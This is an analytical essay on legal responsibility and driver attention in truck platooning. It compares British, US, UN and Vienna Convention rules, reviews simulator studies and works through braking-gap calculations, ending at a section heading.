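| The system overrates the truck's brakes and sets too short a gap | No | Plenty | Ending the platoon | Yes |
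| Fog thickens but the operations centre still permits platooning | Yes | Plenty | Ending the platoon | In law, yes; in practice it depends on the employer |

The entries are judgements, and experiments could change several of them, especially those on knowledge and time. But steering is the main remedy only for the drifting truck. In the other cases the driver mostly needs to be able to brake or end the platoon. A legislature worried about those failures would do better to protect the driver's power to override, and to require warnings and training that help the driver recognise when to override.

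### What limited control can still do

A safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't work against every failure. Bainbridge thought people can be impressive problem solvers when they have enough time. She suggested that thoroughly practised responses might gain them some time when a failure is fast but not instantaneous. Critics who argue from accidents also see a biased sample, because successful interventions rarely lead to an investigation. For example, there was no crash to investigate when the rear driver in Florida's pilot saw cars about to cut in and braked.

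Green himself cites one such success, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He leaves open how much human oversight could improve with better design, but he doubts that training can stop people from deferring to machines.

Steering drivers do catch some failures, so their control is not always nominal. But supporters can't use those cases to justify a following distance too short for the driver to catch a braking fault.

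Holding drivers responsible may also be useful when they could not have prevented the crash. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. Calvert and colleagues say that drivers who don't realise they are in charge are likely to pay less attention. Knowing they are responsible could therefore make drivers more careful over a whole journey, even if it makes no difference in the last half-second before a crash.

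How far this justifies blaming the driver depends on the kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of civil liability require only simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could make the driver's side compensate the victims of a braking fault even though the driver could not have prevented it, but it could just as well make the developer pay. Punishing the driver for that fault would be unfair, and prosecutors might struggle to persuade a court to do it.

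## The case for basing responsibility on monitoring or on the manufacturer

A state can hold someone responsible for a platoon's braking without basing that responsibility on who steers. Some reformers would base it on whether anybody has to watch the road. Anyone who does would be the driver, however little they do with their hands, and if no one has to watch, nobody in the vehicle would be the driver. Others would make the developer responsible for what its automation does, much as drivers are responsible for their own driving. Britain has enacted a version of the first approach that borrows from the second.

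### Britain's line between assistance and self-driving

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, Britain's official law reform bodies, set out the reasoning in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). They accepted that automation improves by degrees and that a very good assistance system may look much like a self-driving one. But they thought responsibility could not be graded in the same way, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". People find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and a driver who isn't looking at the road or thinking about it can do little about an imminent collision. The law can't fairly punish people for failing to see something when it has allowed them to stop watching.

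The commissions distinguished three things a person might have to watch: the road, the condition of the vehicle, and the way the automation drives. They recommended that a vehicle count as self-driving only if it is safe without a person watching any of them. The person may still have to answer a "transition demand", a clear signal from the vehicle to take over within a set time. To explain how this differs from watching, SAE's guidance uses the example of a fire alarm, which people can hear without listening for it.

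Other countries expect more of someone who isn't watching. German law requires the user to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer cope, and French law requires them to make way for emergency vehicles. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 system, which drives itself but may ask for help, to deal with a burst tyre. The commissions rejected all such duties. They pointed out that even attentive drivers often handle a burst tyre badly, and 612 people died in American crashes involving one in 2019.

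Parliament adopted most of this in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally, at least in some places and conditions. It travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must write its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a manufacturer or software developer, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test.

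Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" while the automation is engaged if they could take control but are "not controlling" the vehicle. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs a red light, the regulator takes the matter up with the self-driving entity.

This immunity normally ends when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, whether or not the user has taken over. The user is then responsible for the driving, unless the offence results from the vehicle failing to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked vehicle that the user has walked away from. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the vehicle to use the automation where it isn't authorised. A defendant who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were a user-in-charge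 at the time. The law still treats a user-in-charge as the driver for other purposes, so they have to be insured, for example.

A separate statute from 2018 governs compensation. When a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim directly, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### Why a driver who steers gets no immunity

A platoon driver who steers is an ordinary driver in law, not a user-in-charge, even though a machine decides when to brake. First, the driver is controlling the vehicle, because "control" in the Act means control of the vehicle's motion, which includes steering. Second, the driver is watching the road in order to intervene, so the truck isn't travelling autonomously. The second reason would still apply if the steering were automated.

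The Act has no intermediate category for someone who controls part of the motion. A British rule like Florida's would therefore also deny the driver immunity. The commissions might reply that this is right, since a driver who steers has to look at the road anyway. That answers the worry that the driver's attention will wander, but immunity under the Act doesn't depend on whether the driver had time to prevent a crash.

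The user-in-charge rules did not take effect when the Act passed, and the government has since aimed to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. It put passenger services first, planning pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026. In December 2025 it opened a call for evidence on the detailed rules for the rest of the scheme. Ministers can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles has passed both Houses of Parliament, and nobody can be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle.

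### The Vienna Convention and its missing driver

European countries' rules must also comply with the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that Britain ratified in 2018 and the United States has not joined. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops.

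Countries have loosened the treaty twice. An amendment in force since 2016 treats a driving system as compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets international vehicle standards, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A platoon system with an off switch qualifies even if the driver couldn't use the switch in time. Reading Florida's "systems command" as a power to disengage has the same weakness.

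Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, goes further by treating the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its operation. This applies only in the country whose rules the system meets. The treaty defines such a system as one that exercises all of "dynamic control", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events.

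A platoon system that leaves steering to a person does only part of the driving, so Article 34 bis doesn't apply and the following truck still needs a human driver. Where the article does apply, it removes the need for a driver, but each country has to decide for itself who pays after a crash.

### What UN Regulation 171 asks of the driver and the manufacturer

International vehicle standards that have the vehicle check on the driver are meant to make a duty to monitor, like Minnesota's, easier to enforce. The main one, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), covers "driver control assistance systems" in cars, buses and trucks. These are Level 2 systems, so the driver remains responsible throughout.

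The regulation sets time limits for warning the driver when the vehicle is travelling above 10 kilometres an hour. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel must get a warning within five seconds, or within ten if the system can confirm that they are looking where they should. A driver who looks away from the road, even at the dashboard, must also get a warning within five seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the warning must grow stronger within three more seconds, and the system must begin to bring the vehicle to a safe stop within another ten.

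At 65 miles an hour, a truck covers about 475 feet in the first five seconds. Driver monitoring is reasonable protection against a driver who has fallen asleep or is reading a phone. It can't ensure that the driver is looking ahead when a truck 50 feet in front brakes, which leaves about half a second to react. The regulation's introduction also states that monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road.

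A requirement that would matter more to a platoon is that manufacturers must design the system so that its failures "remain controllable" for the driver, taking account of the driver's likely reaction time. A developer could hardly show this for a braking failure at a 50-foot gap if the driver were the only backup, so it would have to add an automatic backup or lengthen the gap. The requirement addresses the weakness in Florida's definition, because the manufacturer has to show before the vehicle goes on sale that the driver can do the assigned job.

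However, the regulation applies only to systems that assist with both steering and speed, so it doesn't cover the simplest platoons, in which the driver of a following truck does all the steering. The rule that a vehicle's failures be controllable therefore doesn't apply to these trucks, even though they leave more of the driving to the driver. Other vehicle standards still apply to their brakes. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations at all.

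Later amendments to the regulation rely less on monitoring drivers' hands and more on monitoring their eyes. The first set became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) notice. The amended text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2025, allows a system to stop requesting hands on the wheel on motorways at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but is stricter about repeated glances away from the road. If a driver looks back at the road after a warning and then looks away again for one second within the next two seconds, the system must immediately give another warning. It must also resist tricks such as tapping the wheel to silence a request.

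According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules, those amendments also aimed for "string stability", which means that when the first vehicle in a line brakes, those behind it do not brake progressively harder. Engineers who design vehicle platoons work on the same problem.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards committee adopted a second set of rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. These allow the system to begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that drivers may take their hands off the wheel for this on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere. It thinks the rules put the marketing of new features first. In *UNECE talks could accelerate "Level 2++" driving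 in Europe*, ETSC objects that people can look ahead while thinking about something else, especially if they believe the car has the situation under control.

Some governments had doubts too. At a working meeting in January, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the new freedoms might bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions had been safe enough. The chair of the group drafting the amendments replied, without giving that evidence, that each set added new uses and was not meant to repair safety defects. In May the working party sent further changes to the two earlier versions of the regulation for a vote in November.

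Norway's objection concerns a central weakness of the monitoring approach. A manufacturer can automate nearly everything and keep the driver legally responsible by requiring them to look ahead. The British commissions wanted manufacturers to gain a commercial advantage from vehicles that are safe without human monitoring. But a manufacturer whose vehicle no longer requires monitoring also takes on the duties of a self-driving entity, and it can avoid those duties by stopping just short of that point.

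### A computer with a driver's duty of care

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would remove much of that reward for stopping short. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023) and related papers, they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care to other road users as a human driver. If a person who drove the same way would have been negligent, a court would find the computer driver negligent and hold the manufacturer responsible.

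A victim can already sue a manufacturer over a defective product, and at least one American jury has made a carmaker pay part of the damages after a crash with driver assistance engaged. But proving a defect in driving software usually takes experts to examine its design, and their fees may exceed the damages for a modest injury. Under the computer-driver rule, the victim would only have to show that the vehicle drove badly, and a recording of it running a red light could be enough.

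The "awkward middle" of the title is the period when a person and a computer share the driving or one is handing over to the other. If responsibility fell on whoever was in control at the moment of impact, a manufacturer could escape it by having the automation disengage just before a crash. Widen and Koopman would therefore give the human time to regain awareness before they could be blamed for the driving. If the person and the manufacturer were both at fault, a court could divide responsibility between them. The British transition period works similarly, but it protects people from prosecution, whereas Widen and Koopman are mainly concerned with who pays.

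The principle also has support outside academia. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving, and warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who have to supervise such systems.

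Platoons are a harder case for Widen and Koopman, who write mainly about vehicles that can steer themselves, because a legislature would have to extend their rule to a system that controls only speed. The extension seems reasonable, since bad braking injures people just as bad steering does. But the computer and the human would then be driving the same truck at the same time, with no handover to mark where one's duty ends and the other's begins.

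### One lost message under each rule

Suppose two trucks are platooning at 65 miles an hour, 50 feet apart. The lead driver brakes hard. The radio message that should trigger the rear truck's brakes is lost, and so are the repeats. The rear truck brakes one second late, when its radar detects that the truck ahead is slowing. If both trucks brake equally hard, a one-second delay requires a gap of about 95 feet, so the rear truck hits the trailer and injures the lead driver. The rear driver had both hands on the wheel, was watching the road, and had received no warning.

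| Rule | The rear driver | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Florida: a person steers | Complied with the definition, which does not settle liability | Answers only under general law, such as product liability |
| Minnesota: a person monitors | Complied, because they were monitoring | Answers only under general law |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Has no immunity, but a prosecutor must still prove an offence | Has no duties as a self-driving entity, because the truck is not self-driving |
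| Vienna Convention | Must keep a safe distance and be able to control the truck | Not covered |
| UN Regulation 171, if the truck also steered itself | Remains responsible for the driving | Had to show the approval authority that drivers could control such a failure |
| Computer driver, extended to braking | Answers only for their own carelessness | Answers if a careful human would not have driven that way |

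On these facts, the rules based on monitoring may leave nobody clearly responsible. In a British prosecution for careless driving, the court would compare the rear driver with a competent and careful driver, who could not have braked sooner. The prosecutor would have to argue that following at 50 feet was itself careless, which would be hard if the authorities had approved the platoon and the system had set the gap. The injured driver would have much the same difficulty suing the rear driver for negligence, and would then have to bring a claim against the developer for a defective product.

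If the rear truck had been fully self-driving and authorised under the Act, its insurer would have to pay the injured driver without proof of fault, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. A victim can therefore have a surer claim against a truck with more automation than against one whose driver steers. This follows from the sharp line that the commissions wanted, and is one of the better reasons to doubt that the line should determine compensation as well as criminal guilt.

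The computer-driver rule makes the developer responsible because the computer was negligent in following the truck so closely. Its reaction time was at least as good as a careful person's, since a human who reacts within one second is doing well. But a careful person who needed a second to react would not follow a truck at 50 feet. That gap was safe only while the messages arrived, and a developer can foresee that radio links sometimes fail. Under rules like Peloton's, the developer's system also chooses the gap.

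The blame would shift toward the rear driver if they had ignored a clear warning of the link failure that appeared 20 seconds before the lead truck braked. They would have had time to end the platoon and drop back. Minnesota's rule would then count against them, as would ordinary negligence. A court applying Widen and Koopman's approach could divide the damages, because the driver failed to act and the developer let the truck stay at 50 feet without a working link. A duty to monitor is therefore useful when the driver has notice of a failure and time to respond.

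### Can people do what these rules ask, and will they still try?

Critics say monitoring duties punish people for normal human limits on attention. Bainbridge's doubts about sustained attention apply to a long motorway drive, and the British commissions relied on similar research, but only to protect people whose vehicles are self-driving. The user of an advanced Level 2 system, who may have less to do than a platoon driver, still has the full duty to watch. The commissions' own report quotes Koopman and a co-author, who explain that this is dangerous because a system may fail often enough to be a serious risk but too rarely to keep its supervisor alert.

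Defenders can reply that cameras make the duty more realistic because they detect lapses before a crash. This improves on Minnesota's rule, which depends on a person's unaided attention. But a fair monitoring rule would hold people responsible only for failures they had enough notice and time to correct, as Regulation 171's controllability requirement implies.

Manufacturer liability invites the opposite complaint, that if the developer pays for the machine's mistakes, drivers may leave cut-ins and fog to the machine, and fleets may stop disciplining drivers who do. Calvert and colleagues point out that drivers are less attentive when they don't realise they are in charge, which supports this worry.

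The worry is weaker for the driver than for the fleet. A driver 50 feet behind a trailer has a strong reason to avoid hitting it, whoever pays for the damage. The fleet's owner isn't in the cab and may respond mainly to costs. Dividing responsibility according to fault would address much of the worry, since a fleet whose driver ignored a car cutting in would still pay its share. But it would bring back some of the expense that Widen and Koopman want to avoid, because the parties would argue over what the driver saw and when.

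Platoons make it harder to work out who was at fault. The radio in the lead truck may belong to one fleet and the braking software in the rear truck to another company, and interference from a third party may have blocked a message between the trucks. Naming one responsible company in advance, as the British Act does for self-driving vehicles, would spare the victim from having to find out. The Act also requires that company to be of good financial standing, which matters when the developer is a young firm that a large claim might bankrupt.

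## Does steering keep a driver attentive to the traffic ahead?

Supporters of human steering say that it keeps a driver looking at the road, which matters because fault often depends on what the driver saw and when. Studies, mostly in simulators, support a more modest claim. On an open motorway, people who steer while a machine controls the speed seem to behave more like ordinary drivers than people who control the speed while a machine steers. The evidence is much weaker for someone steering a few metres behind a trailer.

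### Giving up the speed or giving up the steering

The most direct test is *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012), a University of Leeds simulator study that compared drivers who kept the steering with drivers who kept the speed. The 49 participants, who all drove at least 8,000 miles a year, sat in a Jaguar cab inside a projection dome, which slid along tracks so that they could feel the car turn and brake. Everyone drove the same 55 miles of motorway three times, staying in the middle lane. The first drive was fully manual. On the second, 25 drivers steered while the car held its speed at 70 miles an hour, and the other 24 controlled the speed while the car steered. On the third, the car did both for everyone.

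Each drive took about 45 minutes, and little happened. Drivers could listen to the radio, read a magazine, put on make-up, do a puzzle, eat or watch a DVD whenever they felt comfortable doing so.

| Activity | Task kept on the second drive | First drive (manual) | Second drive (one task automated) | Third drive (both automated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of eating | Steering | 9 | 17 | 14 |
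| Episodes of eating | Speed | 3 | 22 | 33 |
| Share of the drive with a DVD running | Steering | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Share of the drive with a DVD running | Speed | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

Drivers in both groups ate more, but the increase was far larger among those who had handed over the steering. The DVD player is more worrying than eating because a film keeps drivers' eyes off the road for longer. Drivers who still steered played DVDs for only slightly more of the second drive than of the first, while those who had handed over the steering played them for nearly a fifth of the time. Eye tracking suggests that this second group was watching, since their glances shifted towards the side of the car where the screen was.

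Carsten and colleagues explain the difference by what each task requires the driver to see. Once a driver has settled on a speed on a clear motorway, keeping to it mostly means correcting small errors after they appear. A driver who is steering has to keep looking ahead, because they must start turning the wheel for a bend before the car reaches it. A driver who has handed over the steering only needs to check now and then for slower traffic ahead.

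Earlier work they cite fits this account. Young and Stanton found in 1997 that ACC left drivers' workload about the same as in manual driving, while automatic steering reduced it. Van Winsum and Godthelp found that drivers on bends typically stayed at least 2.5 seconds away from crossing a lane line, more time than drivers usually leave before they would hit a vehicle ahead.

The result is less solid than the table suggests. Twenty-four of the 49 drivers never switched the DVD player on, so the other 25 account for the whole difference. If the two kinds of automation had the same effect on DVD use, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one on the second drive about 9 per cent of the time. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 5 per cent. The differences between the groups in how much they looked at the road ahead and in heart rate, which the researchers used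 as a sign of effort, also missed that cutoff. The researchers report no test for the eating counts.

Both groups looked at the road ahead significantly less on the second drive than on the first. Either steering kept drivers less attentive than full manual control did, or they looked less because they were growing familiar with the road. The study can't separate the two explanations because everyone did the drives in the same order. The researchers chose that order to see how experience with one system carried over to the next. Their check for drowsiness found no consistent rise from drive to drive. The order doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since both followed it.

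The instructions may matter more. The researchers told drivers that the automation was fully reliable, though they also told them to take as much care as on a real road. A driver has little reason not to watch a film after being given that assurance in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. So even if the difference between the groups is real, how much drivers ate or watched DVDs is a poor guide to what people would do in traffic.

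The explanation also depends on an open road ahead, which a following truck in a platoon does not have. The Leeds drivers rarely had a car close in front. In a following truck, the trailer ahead hides much of the road, so the driver has less of a preview to steer by, and most needs to watch the gap. Lane keeping also does not require the driver to look ahead often enough. A driver who has two seconds before crossing a line can look away for one of them, which is too long if the automatic braking fails when the truck is 50 feet behind another.

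### Ten metres behind another truck

Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017), in *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning*, tested drivers in a platoon with a shorter gap than any that Peloton ran. Working at Sweden's road research institute, they had 24 male truck drivers each complete three 45-minute drives in a moving simulator, at 82 kilometres an hour. On one drive, they used ordinary cruise control, with no truck to follow. On another, the truck controlled its own speed and followed ten metres (about 0.44 seconds) behind a second truck while the driver steered. On the remaining drive, the truck also steered.

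On a questionnaire, drivers rated their mental load significantly higher when they steered in the platoon than when the truck did everything. They also rated it higher than with ordinary cruise control, but that difference narrowly missed significance. An objective test, in which drivers responded to signals at the edge of their vision, showed no difference between the three drives.

Much of the extra effort seems to have gone into keeping the truck straight. In the platoon, drivers reversed the direction of the wheel about eight more times a minute than with cruise control, yet still wandered more within the lane. Hjälmdahl and colleagues cite earlier research in which people steered less well when they could see 15 metres or less of the road ahead. So the trailer in front blocks the view that, according to the Leeds account, keeps a steering driver attentive. A driver in this position can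 work hard at steering and have less attention left for a car about to cut in.

National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes a much smaller effect on real motorways. Drivers who steered linked trucks 0.8 seconds apart rated their workload only about 0.6 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 100, than when driving outside a platoon. That difference is too small to suggest that platooning overloads or bores drivers. But the drivers were a few specialists from the truck's manufacturer, and they had to break up the platoon before nine in ten junctions, which must have helped keep them occupied.

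Before the road trials, the British researchers also modelled what drivers would be able to see, and found that most of those following in a platoon would be unable to see the electronic message signs and direction signs beside the road. They would have to rely on the lead driver to obey a temporary speed limit. This caused no trouble in the trials, but a following driver could watch the road attentively and still not know that the lane was closed half a mile ahead.

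Being busy does not keep a driver awake either. Hjälmdahl and colleagues conclude that drivers became sleepier in a platoon than with cruise control, whether they steered or driving was fully automated. Their tests clearly support this only for full automation, which raised sleepiness by 1.4 points on a nine-point scale. In both kinds of platoon, drivers were sleepier in heavy traffic with fog than in light traffic, but this did not happen with cruise control. Fog always came last, so the change may reflect time at the wheel. Staring at the back of a trailer may also make people drowsy, whoever is steering. Hjälmdahl and colleagues fairly say that steering delayed or softened sleepiness without preventing it.

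Drivers trusted the platoon less than ordinary cruise control, whether or not they steered. Distrust can keep people alert, but it would probably wear off with experience. The researchers report that drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher in the platoon, and suspect that the drivers overestimated it. But a higher score may mean less awareness, because the researchers treated a higher score on the companion scale for trust as a sign of less trust.

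### Drivers who leave the gap to the system

American researchers have run experiments on how drivers use their attention when they steer and CACC controls the gap. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (Inman, Jackson and Philips, 2016) describes the first experiment, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Summary Report* (2017) covers it and three later ones.

In a car simulator, 49 people drove 39 miles in a string of vehicles 1.1 seconds apart. Most of them steered while CACC controlled the gap, and a control group of twelve did both themselves. Everyone could use the radio or a phone. The estimated probability that a driver would use such a diversion was 0.52 with CACC and 0.36 without it, a statistically significant difference. Drivers with CACC also reported a lower workload. Pupil and skin measurements showed no sign that they were less alert, but this is weak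 evidence because much of the data was poor.

Steering therefore didn't keep these drivers as attentive as manual drivers. But FHWA acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The control group had a display that showed whether they were keeping the right gap, and watching it may have left them less time for other things. It also took their eyes off the road, so although radios and phones distracted them less often, they may not have watched the traffic any more closely.

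The workload result seems to contradict the Swedish and British ones, in which drivers found platooning slightly harder. The results probably differ because the studies compared platooning with different kinds of driving. Holding a 1.1-second gap unaided for 39 miles is more demanding than using ordinary cruise control on a clear road. In Britain, the comparison was mostly with ACC at about twice the platoon's gap.

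The same experiment bears on the argument that machines should brake while people anticipate. About five minutes into the drive, another vehicle merged in front of the driver and halved the gap. Everyone in the control group braked, but only one of the 36 drivers with CACC did. The others may well have seen the vehicle and correctly judged that the system would open the gap again, so this doesn't prove they were inattentive. But it suggests that drivers soon leave cut-ins to the system, even though these are what platoon developers most wanted them to watch for.

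A later experiment, in FHWA's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), produced results more favourable to automated speed control. Each of its 48 drivers had CACC, lane-keeping assistance, both or neither, and drove in four sessions over about two weeks. At first, all four groups looked through the windscreen about equally. By the third session, drivers with CACC, with or without lane keeping, were doing so more than drivers with no assistance, apparently because they no longer needed to keep checking their speed.

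This study can't settle whether drivers need to steer to stay attentive, because all of them still steered. The lane-keeping system only vibrated the seat near a line and nudged the car back if it crossed. Looking through the windscreen is also a loose measure of attention to traffic, because a driver may be looking at the scenery. When a deer ran out or a barrel rolled across the road, most drivers in every group hit it. Drivers with only lane keeping were the least likely to brake, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

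Other studies that FHWA cites differ on what happens when the car does steer. Strand and colleagues found that after a failure, simulator drivers were more likely to hit a braking vehicle if the car had been steering as well as using ACC than if it had been using ACC alone, which fits the Leeds result. Mars and colleagues found nearly the opposite on bends, where drivers whose car steered itself used some of the attention they saved to look for obstacles further down the road. Automatic steering evidently frees attention, but how drivers use it may depend on how dull the road is and whether they have a distraction such as a DVD player.

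There is less evidence from real roads. FHWA cites one study by Weaver and colleagues, in which people driving a research car were more alert and their minds wandered somewhat less with the automation on than when driving manually. This may be because drivers on a real road are careful with a system until they know it. If so, their attention may fade as the system becomes familiar, and four simulator sessions are too few to rule that out for someone who drives in platoons for a living.

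The British trial was on real roads, but its drivers steered throughout, so it can't show how steering affects attention. A convincing field study would follow the same drivers for months, first with ACC alone and then with automatic steering added, and record what they notice as well as where they look. It would also need current vehicles, because all of these experiments predate the 2025 UN rules that let some systems operate on motorways without prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers who are used to such systems may behave differently from people using automation for the first time.

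### Seeing a hazard and expecting the vehicle to deal with it

A driver can look straight at a hazard and do nothing because they expect the vehicle to respond. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, on a test track, with a car that steered and controlled its own speed very reliably. They explained the system's limits to drivers, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to react to an object in its path, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it.

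Those drivers had their hands on the wheel but weren't steering, so the result may not fully apply to someone who is. Steering might make a person readier to act. But a platoon driver's expectation about the gap could be just as strong, because the system has controlled it correctly for hundreds of miles. When the brake lights of the truck ahead come on, the driver expects their own truck to slow down. To catch a failure, they have to notice that it isn't slowing, and by then the gap is already closing.

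Holding the wheel may help people respond to an obstacle even if it doesn't make them watch the road. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) had 26 people at Delft University of Technology supervise a simulated car that steered and controlled its speed but was programmed not to react to two obstacles. The half who had to keep a hand on the wheel looked away almost as much as the others, 74 per cent of the time compared with 76 per cent. But only two of those 13 failed to react to the first obstacle, compared with ten of the other 13.

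Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that driving is still their job. If so, New York's one-hand rule could do some good even in a car that steers itself. However, the groups were tiny, and the difference between them was gone by the second obstacle, when two people in each group failed to react. The drivers who weren't touching the wheel had apparently learned as much from one surprise as the others had from touching it.

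Drivers need to understand what the system can't do. NatCen, a British research organisation, reviewed evidence on driver assistance and found that many people have a limited understanding of their own responsibilities and overestimate what such systems can do. It also found that misplaced trust makes drivers less attentive and slower to respond. When professional haulage drivers began training for the British trial, some also expected the system to be more automated than it was.

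According to National Highways, the trucks in that trial also did not reliably detect a motorcycle that moved into the gap between them in track tests, so the organisers relied on drivers to intervene. A driver who had seen the system deal with dozens of cars could watch a motorcycle pull in and reasonably assume that the gap would widen. Steering does not correct that assumption, but training or a display that shows which vehicles the truck has detected could.

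### Cameras, and a machine that backs up the driver

Eye-monitoring cameras, on which the UN rules increasingly rely, can catch some of these lapses. The British trucks used a simpler version, a driver-facing camera that flagged phone use and smoking for the safety team to review each day. A camera that gave warnings would probably have stopped most of the DVD watching in Leeds, but it would not have helped the 21 drivers who were already looking at what they hit.

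Cabrall and colleagues tried a more radical change. They let the person drive instead of supervising the machine, and had the machine take over when the person stopped paying attention. Their 91 participants, all students, used a desktop simulator for drives of less than three minutes. Some supervised automation, some drove with the machine as a backup, and some drove with no automation. Everyone also did a memory task on a laptop to one side, which made it hard to keep watching the road. When someone in a backup group looked away for three seconds, the car could take control, steer to the middle of the lane and slow down. It handed control back once they had looked at the road for long enough.

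Having a backup kept drivers involved. They looked away for 54 per cent of the time, about the same as drivers with no automation, while people who supervised the car looked away for 75 per cent. Supervisors failed to respond to 31 per cent of the obstacles, while drivers with a backup failed to notice, or made no attempt to avoid, 3 per cent.

However, drivers with this version of the backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles they met, while drivers with no automation hit none. In 19 of those collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the machine. Cabrall and colleagues attribute another 18 to faults in their prototype. Better engineering might prevent most of these, but a backup that takes over at the wrong moment can still stop an attentive driver from avoiding an obstacle.

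The researchers also varied when the backup system took over. The first version did so whenever the driver looked away for too long, and the second only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something it had detected. The first controlled the car for 56 per cent of the time and the second for 17 per cent. Drivers who could see on the dashboard when the backup was active were happier with the second. For some groups the researchers hid the backup altogether, reasoning that people can't rely too much on a system they don't know they have. Hiding it made no measurable difference in these short drives. It would be hard to defend on a public road, because drivers who are responsible for a vehicle need to know what it will do.

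This reversal of roles would not make close following safer, because it depends on a person who can drive unaided. A platoon could use it for steering, with the driver steering and lane-keeping assistance as backup, as the British trucks did. Using it for braking would require a gap long enough for human reactions, which would lose much of the fuel saving.

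## Can the person who steers correct a braking failure in time?

The gap a human driver needs in order to react can be partly calculated. Suppose the driver of the following truck has both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the trailer ahead, as supporters of human steering hope. The truck in front brakes hard, and the automation does nothing.

### Nineteen metres and a second and a half

When two trucks brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if its braking delay is no longer than its time gap. A gap of 0.8 seconds allows a delay of up to 0.8 seconds, regardless of the speed or how hard both trucks brake.

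We can use realistic numbers from Britain's HelmUK trial. According to National Highways, its trucks platooned at 53 miles an hour (23.7 metres a second) with a gap of 19 metres, or 0.8 seconds, and the system could brake at up to 6 metres per second squared in an emergency. For the driver's delay, we can use Peloton's figure of 1.5 seconds for manual driving.

In those 1.5 seconds the lead truck slows by 9 metres a second, and the gap shrinks by 6.75 metres. The follower's driver then brakes equally hard, which keeps the speed difference at 9 metres a second, so the follower closes the remaining 12.25 metres in another 1.4 seconds. The trucks collide about 2.9 seconds after the lead truck began to brake, at a closing speed of 9 metres a second, or 20 miles an hour.

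| What the following driver does | Time until impact | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 2.5 s | 15 m/s (34 mph) |
| Brakes fully after 1.5 s | 2.9 s | 9 m/s (20 mph) |
| Brakes fully after 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 6 m/s (13 mph) |
| Brakes fully after 0.8 s | No impact | – |

Braking too late to prevent a crash can still make it much less severe. The energy absorbed in a collision rises with the square of the closing speed, so a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds removes nearly two-thirds of it, which could save a life. But if the brakes themselves have failed, and not just the system that commands them, pressing the pedal does nothing.

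Florida's definition reserves steering for the driver, who could try to swerve to avoid the trailer. To clear it, the truck has to move sideways by about its own width, 2.6 metres. If the truck can accelerate sideways at 3 metres per second squared, a generous assumption because some loaded trucks roll over at little more than that, the move takes at least 1.3 seconds after the delay, so the truck is clear after 2.8 seconds. Braking fully at the same time gives the driver 2.9 seconds before impact, which leaves almost no margin. Without braking, the driver has only 2.5 seconds, and the truck hits the corner of the trailer.

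A real swerve would take longer, because a truck needs time to begin turning and its trailer follows later. The driver also has to stop the sideways movement. Even if that happens just as quickly, the truck moves another 2.6 metres sideways. The whole swerve would carry it from the middle of a 12-foot lane across the next lane and about a metre over the far edge, so one empty lane alongside isn't enough.

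### A crash hidden from view

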